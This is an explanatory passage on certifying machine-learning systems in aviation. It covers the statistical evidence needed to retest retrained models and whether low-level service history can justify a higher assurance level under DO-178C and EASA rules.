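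### How much evidence a retrained model needs

When monitoring shows that a model no longer fits current conditions, the developer can train a new version on newer data. The developer can largely reuse the records of the ODD, the data process and the aircraft hardware, but not the old test results, as Schweighofer and colleagues point out.

The new test also has to cover the old conditions, because neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new data overwrites what they learned before. A detector retrained on snow might get worse in haze, much as Waymo's new predictions disrupted its vehicles' behavior around buses.

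Repeated updates also give inadequate versions more chances to pass by luck. One of the two remedies Schweighofer and colleagues propose is fixed-sequence testing, in which each test gives an inadequate version at most a 5% chance of passing, and testing stops once a version fails. Versions after the first inadequate one are tested only if that one passes, so the chance that any inadequate version passes is also at most 5%. If the limit is failure in 0.1% of landings, each version needs about 3,000 landings without a failure.

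Ending the program after one failure is harsh. The alternative, the fallback procedure, divides the 5% among the versions in advance, much like the earlier scheme of halving the allowance at each attempt, but when a version passes, its share is added to the next version's. If the first version has 2.5% and the second 1.25%, the second needs about 4,400 landings if the first fails but only about 3,300 if it passes, because the second can then use both shares.

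A small update may need less labeling, because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same images and examine only those on which they disagree. Suppose the old version has an error of at most 3%, and in 15,000 independent images the new one is wrong 30 times where the old one was right. The new version's error is then at most about 3.3%, with 90% confidence for the two limits together. This result depends on the old limit, so if the developer retrained the model because conditions had changed, the old limit no longer applies and the new version needs a full test.

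### Whether service at a low level can earn a higher one

A company with a successful pilot aid will want to use the aid's flight record to support a more critical function. In conventional practice, DO-178C lets applicants argue from service history if the software and its environment have stayed the same and operators have reported problems reliably.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each make 500 approaches a year at the end of two-hour flights, and an automatic comparison with the runway's known position finds no wrong guidance in the first year. The failure rate is then below 6 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, with 95% confidence. That is good evidence that the system meets the limit for a Major failure condition, which is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for large airplanes. The limit for a Hazardous one is 10⁻⁷, so the fleet would need 30 years without a failure to show with the same confidence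 that the system meets it.

It would also need 30 years without an update, while airports, cameras and traffic changed. The developer could hardly leave the model unchanged for that long, and each retrained version would have to rebuild most of its record. Pilots also choose when to use an aid, and probably avoid it in conditions where it performs poorly. An aircraft that lands itself would also have to handle those conditions.

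EASA says it will revisit its ban on levels A and B once the industry has gained experience with machine learning techniques. This refers to the techniques in general and is not a commitment about any individual product. EASA could learn from service at level C whether its data requirements, test sets and monitors predict performance in operation. If they do, it could reasonably raise the limit, but an applicant for level B would still have to supply the evidence for its own system.
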